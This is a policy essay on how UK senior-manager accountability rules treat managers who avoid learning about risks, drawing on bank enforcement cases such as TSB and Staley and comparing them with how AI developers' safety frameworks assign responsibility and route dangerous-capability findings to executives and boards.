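Regulators use a list of factors to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps. Skillcast's *SMCR duty of responsibility* summarises some of them, including the manager's role, how long they have held it, what controls they put in place, what information they had, and what they did with it. Managers could infer from the last two that having less information is safer.

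But under its full guidance, the FCA also considers what the manager should have known and whether they took reasonable steps to inform themselves. Its examples of failing to do so include not pressing for an adequate explanation of a problem because they aren't an expert, losing track of something they have delegated, not getting an outside opinion when one was needed, and paying too little attention to unusually profitable business. The last example seems especially relevant to AI companies, where an executive would least like to delay the launch of the model that brings in the most money.

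Ignorance can still be a good defence. The FCA tries to avoid hindsight, and asks what a competent manager in the same position would have done at the time. The table applies this to some common kinds of ignorance:

| Why the manager did not know | Does ignorance help? |
|---|---|
| No reasonable check would have found the problem | Yes, this should be a complete answer |
| The problem began under a predecessor | For a while, depending on the handover and how soon the manager reviewed the area |
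| A trusted subordinate hid it | Often, if the manager had checked the subordinate's work properly |
| The manager never asked for reports on a risky activity | No, failing to ask can be the breach |
| The manager told staff to keep bad news out of writing | No, and it raises doubts about the manager's integrity |

The fourth row contains the main advance over the wilful blindness doctrine, because it could apply to an AI officer who never funded a safety team. Regulators could ask why someone responsible for the safety of advanced models had nobody investigating it, and they would not have to show that the officer was dishonest.

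The officer who read only the lawyers' summaries would also be in more trouble, because a manager who sees a vague line in a summary needs a reason for not asking about it.

The test has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, "reasonable" depends partly on what other managers do, so if no company in an industry tests for some danger, it is hard to call any one manager unreasonable for not testing. Second, the warnings a manager has already read still raise the standard, as they do under the Model Penal Code's version of negligence.

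Ignorance protects managers most against the heaviest penalty. The Commission proposed a criminal offence of reckless misconduct by senior bankers, and Parliament created a narrower one, with a maximum sentence of seven years, for decisions that cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors have to prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure. A manager who never ordered the analysis that would have revealed the danger could still lose their career under the conduct rules, but has a decent chance of avoiding prison.

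### Who has to prove it

The Commission wanted managers to prove that they had behaved properly. Parliament agreed in 2013 but dropped the rule before it took effect.

| Version | What triggers it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2013 | Successful enforcement action against the firm for a specified failing | The manager must show that they took all reasonable steps |
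| Presumption of responsibility, which Parliament enacted in 2013 but never brought into force | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area | The manager must satisfy the regulator that they took the steps reasonably expected of them |
| Duty of responsibility, in force since May 2016 | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area | The regulator must show that the manager did not take those steps |

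In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption, which was due to start with the rest of the regime in March 2016. It planned to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and thought the presumption would be disproportionate for them. Banks had also disliked the presumption intensely. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, called the switch a change of process, not of substance. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* now states that the burden of proof lies with the regulators.

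Bailey was right that the steps a manager has to take are almost the same under both rules. But the burden of proof decides the outcome when there isn't enough evidence either way, and strategic ignorance tends to leave too little evidence. Suppose a bank's software mishandles customers' payments for a year. The manager says she asked about it at several meetings, but nobody took minutes. Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that she didn't do enough, whereas the presumption would have required her to prove that she did, which would have been hard without minutes.

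Who bears the burden of proof could determine whether the officer in the earlier liability model orders a test. With that model's invented numbers, a proper test costs the officer 0.3, and not testing costs 0.5 multiplied by the chance of a penalty after a disaster. Suppose that, among officers who ran no test, regulators could prove their case against 40%, while only 20% could prove that they had behaved reasonably. Not testing would then cost 0.2 under the duty of responsibility and 0.4 under the presumption. The officer would order the test only under the presumption, even though the required standard of care is the same.

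The presumption would be less useful against an officer who orders a weak test. If the weak test's report convinces the regulator half the time, the officer's total loss from choosing that test is 0.26, and the officer prefers it to the proper test. Reversing the burden of proof gives managers a strong reason to have evidence, but regulators still have to judge whether that evidence is good.

The presumption would also have had drawbacks for honest managers. Someone who had investigated carefully but kept poor records could have lost, so managers would have had a reason to spend time on paperwork that protected them and not the bank's customers. Some capable people might have turned down the jobs. But a manager who looked hard for problems would normally have had more records than one who didn't, so the presumption would mostly have worked against managers who didn't look.

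The Commission's own version was harsher in requiring "all reasonable steps", since a regulator can nearly always name another step. It would also have taken longer to apply to any manager, because it required a successful case against the firm first. Managers would therefore have had a personal reason to oppose any settlement between the firm and the regulator, including one that would have brought the facts out sooner.

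Several other countries have since adopted similar rules. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which replaced an earlier scheme for banks in March 2024, requires executives to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law, and firms must hold back part of executives' bonuses for years. Ireland's regime has applied since July 2024 and includes a duty of responsibility much like the UK's. Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms since 2017 to name managers in charge of eight core functions, including information technology, but relied on existing law for penalties. Under Singapore's guidelines, in effect since 2021, firms should also identify who is responsible for what. Breaking the guidelines is not an offence in itself, though it can affect how the regulator rates the firm. A manager who never asked about a risk would therefore face much the same legal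 question in Ireland as in the UK, but in Singapore the consequences would fall mainly on the firm unless the manager had also broken some other rule.

### Which manager answers for AI

The UK has no senior management function for AI. When the regulators asked for views on AI in 2022, respondents said existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime were enough to deal with the risks, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The regulators have since relied on the general regime instead of writing rules specific to AI.

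The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall first on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the bank's technology, and on the chief risk officer. But each manager is also responsible for what AI does in their own area. If a model decides who gets a loan, the head of lending is responsible for those decisions, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that they could avoid responsibility by blaming the colleague in charge of IT.

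The advantage of this is that the head of lending is likely to notice if the model starts rejecting good customers. But it also brings back some of the old confusion, because the operations chief may assume that the head of lending checked how the model treats applicants, while the head of lending assumes that the technology department did. A good responsibilities map would specify who tests what, since listing AI under four managers might leave each of them with a plausible reason to think it was mainly somebody else's problem.

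In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the MPs thought the regulators were doing too little about AI. The MPs wanted practical guidance on accountability by the end of the year, including how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on a model. Witnesses had told them that some managers struggled to assess the risks of complicated and opaque systems. There was also evidence that fear of personal liability was putting some firms off using AI at all.

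Both complaints are about ignorance, but they call for different responses. Stricter standards might help if managers are using models they don't understand, while clearer standards would help if they are avoiding useful models because they can't tell what the standard is.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's guidance

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, to look at how AI might change personal finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have alongside an AI system. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works with it, and a consultant decides after hearing its recommendations. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer watches while it acts within agreed limits.

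Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well in the first three cases. It is more complicated to apply to approvers, and it runs into real difficulty with observers, because a manager may find it hard to show that anyone had meaningful control. The law is still clear about who is accountable, but that person may have trouble doing the job. For example, if a system makes 50,000 small decisions overnight, the manager is responsible for all of them without having personally considered any.

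No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change. Kirk, Toms and other lawyers at Skadden note in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review doesn't recommend any new senior management functions either. Instead, the review suggests clearer guidance on the reasonable steps managers should take. The lawyers warn firms that merely saying a person is "in the loop" is unlikely to be enough, and advise writing down what that person is supposed to do and when they can step in.

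Like Tsetis, Mills thinks personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth, particularly in a technological race. This is plausible, but Mills does not claim that the regime has already had this effect.

The FCA began to publish the guidance on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice titled *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) says the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It also says that firms like the FCA's promise not to write AI-specific rules, but find it hard to see how the existing ones apply to new situations. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

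David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for products that can act on a user's behalf. The document is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The Senior Managers Regime has a narrower reach, since an AI developer that the FCA doesn't authorise has no senior managers under the Act.

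### What a manager must know about a model nobody can explain

Nobody, including its developers, can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer. Yet a bank could breach the FCA's principles by not understanding how its models make decisions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). If understanding a model required a complete explanation of its answers, no manager could responsibly use large AI models for anything important.

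A more workable reading is that the manager has to understand how the model behaves. Doctors use some anaesthetics without fully knowing why they work, because they know a lot about how they affect patients. Similarly, a head of lending may be unable to say why a model rejected one applicant, but can find out how often it makes mistakes and which customers those mistakes harm. The manager can also find out who can switch the model off and make sure that person knows when to do so.

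The comparison with anaesthetics no longer holds when the model changes. A supplier may update the model, or the model may become less accurate as customers' circumstances move away from those in its training data, which Mills calls model drift. A manager who relies on last year's test may therefore be wrong about how the system performs now. Mills recommends continued testing after launch and controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected limits.

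The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of how hard it is to judge whether a manager is personally culpable. A bank's new AI tool has done well in a pilot, but an adviser warns the manager that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limits in the technology that nobody can yet overcome. The manager approves it anyway, with some imperfect safeguards. Customers now get a decision in two days instead of a month, and 95% of them get the same decision as before. The tool fails badly for the other 5%, who suffer serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but admits the point is arguable.

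Much would depend on what the manager did next. Suppose the tool handles 20,000 cases a month and fails 1,000 customers. A manager who has staff check a sample every week could spot the pattern almost immediately. One who waits for complaints might take six months, by which time the tool would have failed 6,000 customers. Both managers approved the same tool and had the same warning, but only the first can convincingly explain what steps they took to stop the problem from continuing.

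The example also shows why a vague standard can discourage managers from looking for risks. If the manager had never asked for advice, there would be no record of the warning. Under the reasonable steps test, asking should count in the manager's favour, and acting on the answer should count for even more. But managers will be less willing to ask if they think regulators might use the advice to prove they knew the risks. Clearer guidance on which kinds of investigation will protect managers would help. If the guidance is too specific, though, managers may do only what it lists, as land buyers often do with environmental assessments.

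Managers' choice of model also affects how much they can know. If a simple model would predict loan defaults almost as well as an opaque one, a manager who picks the opaque one gives up the chance to explain the model's decisions. Managers usually do this for better performance, not to have an excuse later. In either case, a regulator can ask whether the choice was reasonable at the time.

Mills recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to assess AI models, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms and their suppliers report. An examiner who had tried to make a firm's model fail could ask better questions about it and would be harder to satisfy with a thin report.

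Even a diligent bank manager depends on the model's developer for information about it. The bank can test how the model handles its own customers, but it usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's evaluations, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that detailed checks on a proprietary system may be unrealistic. The manager can ask the developer for its test results and refuse to buy if the answers are poor. But if every supplier gives equally vague answers, a manager could take every reasonable step and still know very little about the model. The executives who could learn more work for the developer, which the regime doesn't cover.

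## What the banking regime changed in practice

Most UK bankers say the Senior Managers Regime has made people more careful and led them to write more down. It is less clear that named managers also look harder for problems. Most of the evidence comes from people the regime governs, and researchers have mainly asked them about responsibility and culture.

### What bankers told their regulators

The largest survey is in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA sent questions to 140 banks and insurers and received 120 replies. In the survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully changed behaviour in the industry for the better.

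These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the respondents were telling their own regulator whether its policy, and their own work, had succeeded. The senior managers who replied were in charge of introducing the regime at their firms, and the firms' answers came from the departments that ran it. Only 83% of the senior managers thought the regime had improved how they and their immediate colleagues worked, a lower share than saw improvement across the industry. The PRA itself urged some caution about a regulator surveying the firms it regulates.

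The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) is based on interviews with 45 people at 15 banks, building societies and similar firms. The FCA did not check their answers against documents. The senior managers could all explain what they were accountable for, but many were uneasy about what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted the FCA to tell them.

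The best check on these answers comes from more junior staff. The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked employees every year whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is a real but modest improvement, and the regime may not have caused all of it. The group of employees surveyed grew during those years, and most firms told the FCA that they had started trying to change their culture before the regime began.

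None of these studies compares managers under the regime with similar managers outside it. A rough comparison would be possible because banks joined in March 2016 and most smaller financial firms only in December 2019. A researcher could check whether, between those dates, banks started finding more of their own problems before customers or regulators did, and whether the smaller firms showed the same change. Insurers would make a poor comparison group because they had a similar scheme for senior staff from 2016.

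### Did managers look harder?

The FCA found that banks had tightened their checks on new products and lines of business, which is the closest thing to evidence that they investigated more. These checks are the banking equivalent of testing an AI model before release. The FCA added that the tighter checks may have made firms more cautious about innovation, and did not think this was a bad outcome if firms got the balance right.

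Managers also seem to pass on more information when they change jobs. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff. The new manager has a strong reason to ask what is wrong with the department, because they can blame a predecessor only for a limited time. The old manager has a reason to answer, because a written warning to a successor is good evidence that they took the problem seriously.

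Firms reported less progress on warnings from staff. Only 47% said the regime had improved their whistleblowing procedures, and 61% said it had improved how they report misconduct, though some firms may have had good procedures already. An executive who wants to know about a dangerous AI model depends much more on staff speaking up than on a good handover.

### More records, and more lawyers

In interviews for Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), some senior industry figures said that managers now made decisions more conscientiously and documented them more clearly. Others described defensive managers who avoided risks or felt they had to "lawyer up". Half the firms in the PRA's survey also thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some put this down partly to uncertainty about what they had to document.

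A manager who is afraid of approving a bad product might order another test, which could protect customers as well as the manager. But the manager could instead ask a lawyer how to word the product's file, or reject a useful product without learning whether it was safe. The interviews show that some managers became more cautious, but not how many of them investigated risks more thoroughly.

Firms also seem to avoid putting criticism of employees in writing. Before hiring for a senior post, a firm must get references covering the candidate's past six years, so that people with poor records can't simply move to another bank. Hickman and Brener heard that firms worry about being sued over a bad reference, and so write cautious or vague ones. The PRA found that employers were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained a criticism. In its survey, though, 85% of firms said the references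 they received were mostly or always good enough.

Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In roughly four and a half years, the PRA received 16 of these reports about senior managers, who as a group held about 7,850 posts, and 104 about less senior staff. The PRA called the total modest. Perhaps few people misbehaved. But firms must report formal written warnings and not informal ones, which gives a firm that would rather not involve the regulator a reason to keep a warning informal.

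### How often anyone is punished

The FCA released its most detailed enforcement figures in November 2024, in reply to a freedom of information request. They cover investigations of senior managers for suspected breaches of the regime.

| Year | Investigations opened | Investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024, to November | 1 | 16 |

Two of the 32 closed investigations ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 ended with no formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the suspected breaches of the regime during the investigation. It did not ban anyone. Of the 23 investigations still open, the FCA listed seven as mainly about honesty, integrity or reputation, three as senior manager failings and three as systems and controls. The last two categories seem most likely to include managers who failed to find something out.

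Enforcement was even rarer in the early years. According to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020), the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine.

More recent figures measure slightly different things. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025) reports that the FCA had 22 open investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules in July 2025. Between June and December 2025, the FCA opened 23 enforcement cases of all kinds, six of them solely about individuals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026). Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* notes that some of the new cases involve suspected failures of personal oversight. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* gives a total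 of 127 open investigations in the FCA's 2025/26 data, covering firms as well as individuals.

The PRA brings fewer cases. Between January 2016 and late 2020 it opened investigations into 26 people, and most of the cases it finished involved conduct from before the regime. Latham & Watkins describes it as quiet on enforcement in recent years and says the industry is still waiting for a really instructive case on the duty of responsibility, the rule under which failing to ask should count as a breach. Managers therefore have written guidance on how much they must find out, but little idea of how a tribunal would apply it.

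### The bank that moved its customers to a new system

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca comes closest to punishing a manager for not finding out. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had belonged to Lloyds and still used Lloyds' computer systems. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run with help from dozens of other suppliers.

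TSB postponed the move once and then went ahead over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed almost immediately. Customers had trouble using their accounts online, by phone and in branches, and TSB did not fully restore normal service until December. In 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. As the project went on, TSB had not formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job, and Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS had confirmed in writing shortly before the move that it was ready, but the confirmation relied partly on other suppliers, some of whom had described what they expected to do rather than what they had done. The PRA thought Abarca should have looked into this more closely.

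Under the regime, part of Abarca's breach was accepting, without enough checking, a letter from the supplier, SABIS, saying that all was well. The PRA did not need to prove that he suspected SABIS was unready. A manager who believed such a letter would have a good defence under the wilful blindness doctrine. An AI company's officer who relied on an outside evaluator's one-page assurance could face the same criticism as Abarca under a similar rule.

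The case is weaker as a deterrent. The fine came five years after the failure and was about one six-hundredth of what the bank paid. Abarca settled, which cut the fine by 30% but meant no tribunal examined how much checking would have been enough. And the PRA acted after a collapse that millions of customers could see. If the platform had happened to work, a fine for the same lack of checking would have been very unlikely.

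### What Jes Staley told the regulator

The best-known case under the regime punished a different kind of conduct and centred on a letter to the regulator. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied in a letter that Staley had read and approved. Barclays said Staley had confirmed that he did not have a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank in December 2015.

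But emails showed that Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and that the two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in the industry, finding that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

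The FCA's case against Staley was about what he allowed Barclays to say in its letter. The FCA did not punish him for failing to find something out, since he already knew about his own friendships. If anyone failed to look, it was Barclays, which had not seen the emails when it wrote the letter and relied heavily on Staley's account.

In another recent case, Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for allegedly not telling it about a US investigation and about action by the Venezuelan authorities to freeze his bank accounts there. He has challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. These cases show that hiding things from the regulator is dangerous, but they involve facts that a manager could hardly avoid knowing. A manager can avoid having to report a bank's hidden weaknesses by never discovering them.

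An earlier case against Staley has more to do with the incentive to look. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior employee he had helped recruit, and Staley tried to identify the author of one of them. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. An executive who tries to identify the author of a warning will probably receive fewer warnings, so punishing this protects one of the main ways bad news reaches senior executives, even if the executive never meant to stay ignorant.

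### Do so few cases mean the threat is weak?

Critics of the regime think a threat that regulators rarely carry out will change little. Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the early figures, said the regime's effectiveness "remains under question". Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concluded from its design and use that "irresolute application" was holding it back. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* (2025) estimates that the FCA is investigating the holders of only about one in 5,000 senior management posts at any time.

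That last figure understates the threat, because most managers have not overseen a disaster and there is no reason to investigate them. An officer deciding whether to order a test cares about the chance of a penalty if they skip it and something goes badly wrong. That chance should be much higher than one in 5,000.

In the liability model, the officer would order a proper test only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 60%. Two penalties in 30 closed investigations is about 7%. The chance for a careless manager is probably higher, because some of the 28 people who faced no formal action presumably did nothing wrong. Being investigated is also unpleasant in itself and can put a career on hold for years. FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 took an average of 42 months, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If an investigation alone were a loss of 5 to the officer, compared with 10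 for the penalty, and always followed a disaster, the officer would order the test once the chance of a penalty exceeded 10%.

The regulators reply that the regime works mainly through supervision. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks banks to name the senior manager responsible for dealing with each major risk. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask who was "on the hook" for its priorities and what would happen if they failed. In an internal survey in 2019, around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold people to account.

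A supervisor's letter that names a manager next to a specific risk can work without any fines. The manager can't later claim to have been unaware of the risk, and will have to give the supervisor some answer about it at the next meeting. But the supervisor has to know about the risk first. If neither of them has thought to ask whether a supplier's system will cope, or whether a model can break into networks, there will be no letter. Hickman and Brener's interviewees found the PRA more consistently engaged than the FCA, and some criticised the FCA for having too few staff and too little expertise. The interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant the regime was failing.

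The FCA's choice of cases leaves a similar gap. According to Latham & Watkins, it is more likely to take enforcement action when a firm is repeatedly not open about the FCA's concerns, is slow to fix problems that supervisors have raised, deliberately misleads people, or causes serious harm. The first three require somebody to know about a problem already, so a manager who has avoided looking is at risk mainly under the fourth, after the harm is done. The FCA has also said it will not be quick to punish firms that are trying to get things right in developing areas such as AI. That should make honest managers less afraid to investigate, provided the FCA can tell them apart from managers who only pretend to try.

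The small number of cases doesn't settle the argument. There would be few disasters to investigate if managers were finding and fixing problems early, but regulators might also find little to investigate, at least for a while, if managers were successfully avoiding bad news.

### What the 2026 reforms would do

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden the regime places on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April after a consultation that drew 58 responses, set out the changes to the law. These changes are now in the Financial Services and Markets Bill. In early November, when the bill was still going through Parliament, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) argued that it could make the FCA faster.

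The reforms keep the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules, so a manager who never asks about a risky activity would be as much in breach as before. The changes mostly affect how much regulators learn about firms and their staff, and so how likely they are to notice a breach.

The biggest cut is to the Certification Regime, which makes firms check every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The regulators published detailed proposals on 22 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would still have to make sure these people were competent, but without the certificates. Several respondents to the Treasury's consultation said the certificate had become a formality. If so, managers would lose little useful information. A few disagreed and thought the certificate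 reinforced a sense of personal responsibility among the people who work for senior managers.

Firms would also report less misconduct to the regulator. They currently report formal written warnings for breaking the conduct rules. Under the proposals, they would report most staff below senior manager level only after a final written warning or a dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to do so. If a bank gave an analyst a first written warning for leaving a failed test out of a report, the regulator would no longer hear about it, even if three other banks had just given warnings for the same thing.

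Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' fears that unsuitable people might get through. The existing checks may be weaker than they sound. In 2020 the PRA said it interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one. Firms had withdrawn 98 applications in the previous year, though, perhaps including some that were about to fail.

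The bill would also remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide when firms need them and what they contain. This change has drawn less attention but could matter more for strategic ignorance, because if the statements become vague, managers could go back to arguing about whose job it was to ask. Little will change if the regulators keep the statements detailed and up to date. The regulators have already given firms more time to report changes in who is responsible for what.

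New guidance cited by Simmons & Simmons works in the other direction. Senior managers can now breach the conduct rules by not taking reasonable steps to make sure their firm tells the regulators what it should, so they can no longer treat the firm's disclosures as the compliance department's problem. But like managers' own duty to disclose, the guidance matters only once somebody has found a problem.

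The FCA accepts that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems, and cites senior managers' accountability as one safeguard. It also estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms could spend some of that on finding problems, though the proposals would not require them to. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and if Parliament passes the bill, the new rules should take effect in the second half of that year.

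## Who answers for dangerous capabilities at AI labs, and how reports reach them

No AI developer has to file anything like the statement of responsibilities that each senior manager at a UK bank has. Outsiders mostly rely on the developers' own frontier safety frameworks to find out who decides what happens to a dangerous model. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's framework comes closest to naming an accountable executive, but neither the frameworks nor these laws make any named officer personally liable for a bad decision.

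### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, makes sure the work has enough resources, and decides what unclear passages mean. The policy doesn't name the officer, but Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, was taking over the role.

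Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the report's risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, so the chief executive would presumably decide.

OpenAI spreads the job more widely. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or their designee, can approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI (2025).

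*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI did not identify the advisory group's members when it published the current framework in 2025. More is public about the board committee. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, stresses that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general let directors consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' profits. That should make it easier for directors to delay a lucrative model if someone tells them why they should.

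OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks. A responsibilities map like this would not satisfy a UK bank's regulator, which requires the map to name individual managers.

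The table adds the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025.

| Developer and framework | Who decides | What finding triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The model could help make chemical or biological weapons, commit serious sabotage, or automate AI research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too |
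| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Internal governance bodies | The model reaches a "critical capability level", so staff must make a case that releasing it is safe |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | A leadership team | A high risk stops release, and a critical risk stops development |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | "Risk owners" take responsibility for areas such as cyberattacks | The model answers at least one in 20 restricted requests during testing |

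Anthropic is less bound to act on findings of dangerous capabilities than it used to be. In the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has treated the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. It would still delay a model in some situations, such as if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

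This change gives labs less reason to avoid testing, because they only have to explain a bad result in a report rather than fix the problem. But testing is also less worthwhile if the result is unlikely to stop anything.

Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for hacking. Its staff test for hacking ability, but if an officer there learned that a model could break into corporate networks by itself, the model might not have crossed any of the policy's thresholds. At OpenAI, the same finding would have serious consequences. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach this level, and then ran more evaluations to find out. This is a good example of a company investigating further after a worrying result, although OpenAI also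 had commercial reasons to measure the skill.

The people who make these decisions can also help change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite may have been sensible, since OpenAI had never had to apply the Critical rules to a real model, but it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it can change after seeing a result.

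None of the five frameworks sets a personal penalty for a decision-maker who makes a wrong decision. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for breaking its policy, but an officer who follows every step and still approves a dangerous model has not broken it. The company could still dismiss that officer. Senior staff, meanwhile, usually own shares whose value depends on successful launches.

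### One result on its way to the board

Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds signs that a new model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon. That capability is one of the policy's thresholds, so the finding should reach the chief executive and the board.

A weak test could miss a dangerous capability, leaving nothing to report. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. One round of evaluations also finished three days late, and the company said the delay improved their quality. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush.

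That year Anthropic also dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power for elicitation and instead required testers to match the effort it expected from attackers. The current policy doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. This flexibility may produce better tests, but it makes a missing test harder to spot.

Staff experts then draft the Risk Report, which must include the evaluations and their results, but other evidence only "as appropriate". If the tester got the worrying answer in an informal trial with unusual prompts, the drafters might describe it as preliminary or leave it out. A finding is probably most likely to be lost at this stage, because the people who read the draft wouldn't know what was missing.

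The reporting schedule can then delay the result. While Anthropic uses the model only internally, the policy doesn't require a Risk Report to cover the model's biological risks, because the rules for internal models concern only sabotage and automated research. When Anthropic releases the model, it must publish a separate analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Otherwise the result can wait for the next regular report. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a result that comes just after that date could wait about seven months.

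A finding is harder to suppress once it is in a draft report. Anthropic has to ask staff to point out weaknesses in the analysis, and their comments go with the report to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and later the board, so an executive who softens the conclusions can't easily hide the objections. Until July 2026, the company had to give the unredacted final report to everyone with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive it, which still makes it hard for an executive to claim later that nobody knew.

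The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it and made their decision. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk. After receiving the report, the trust can ask for an outside review. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission one only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

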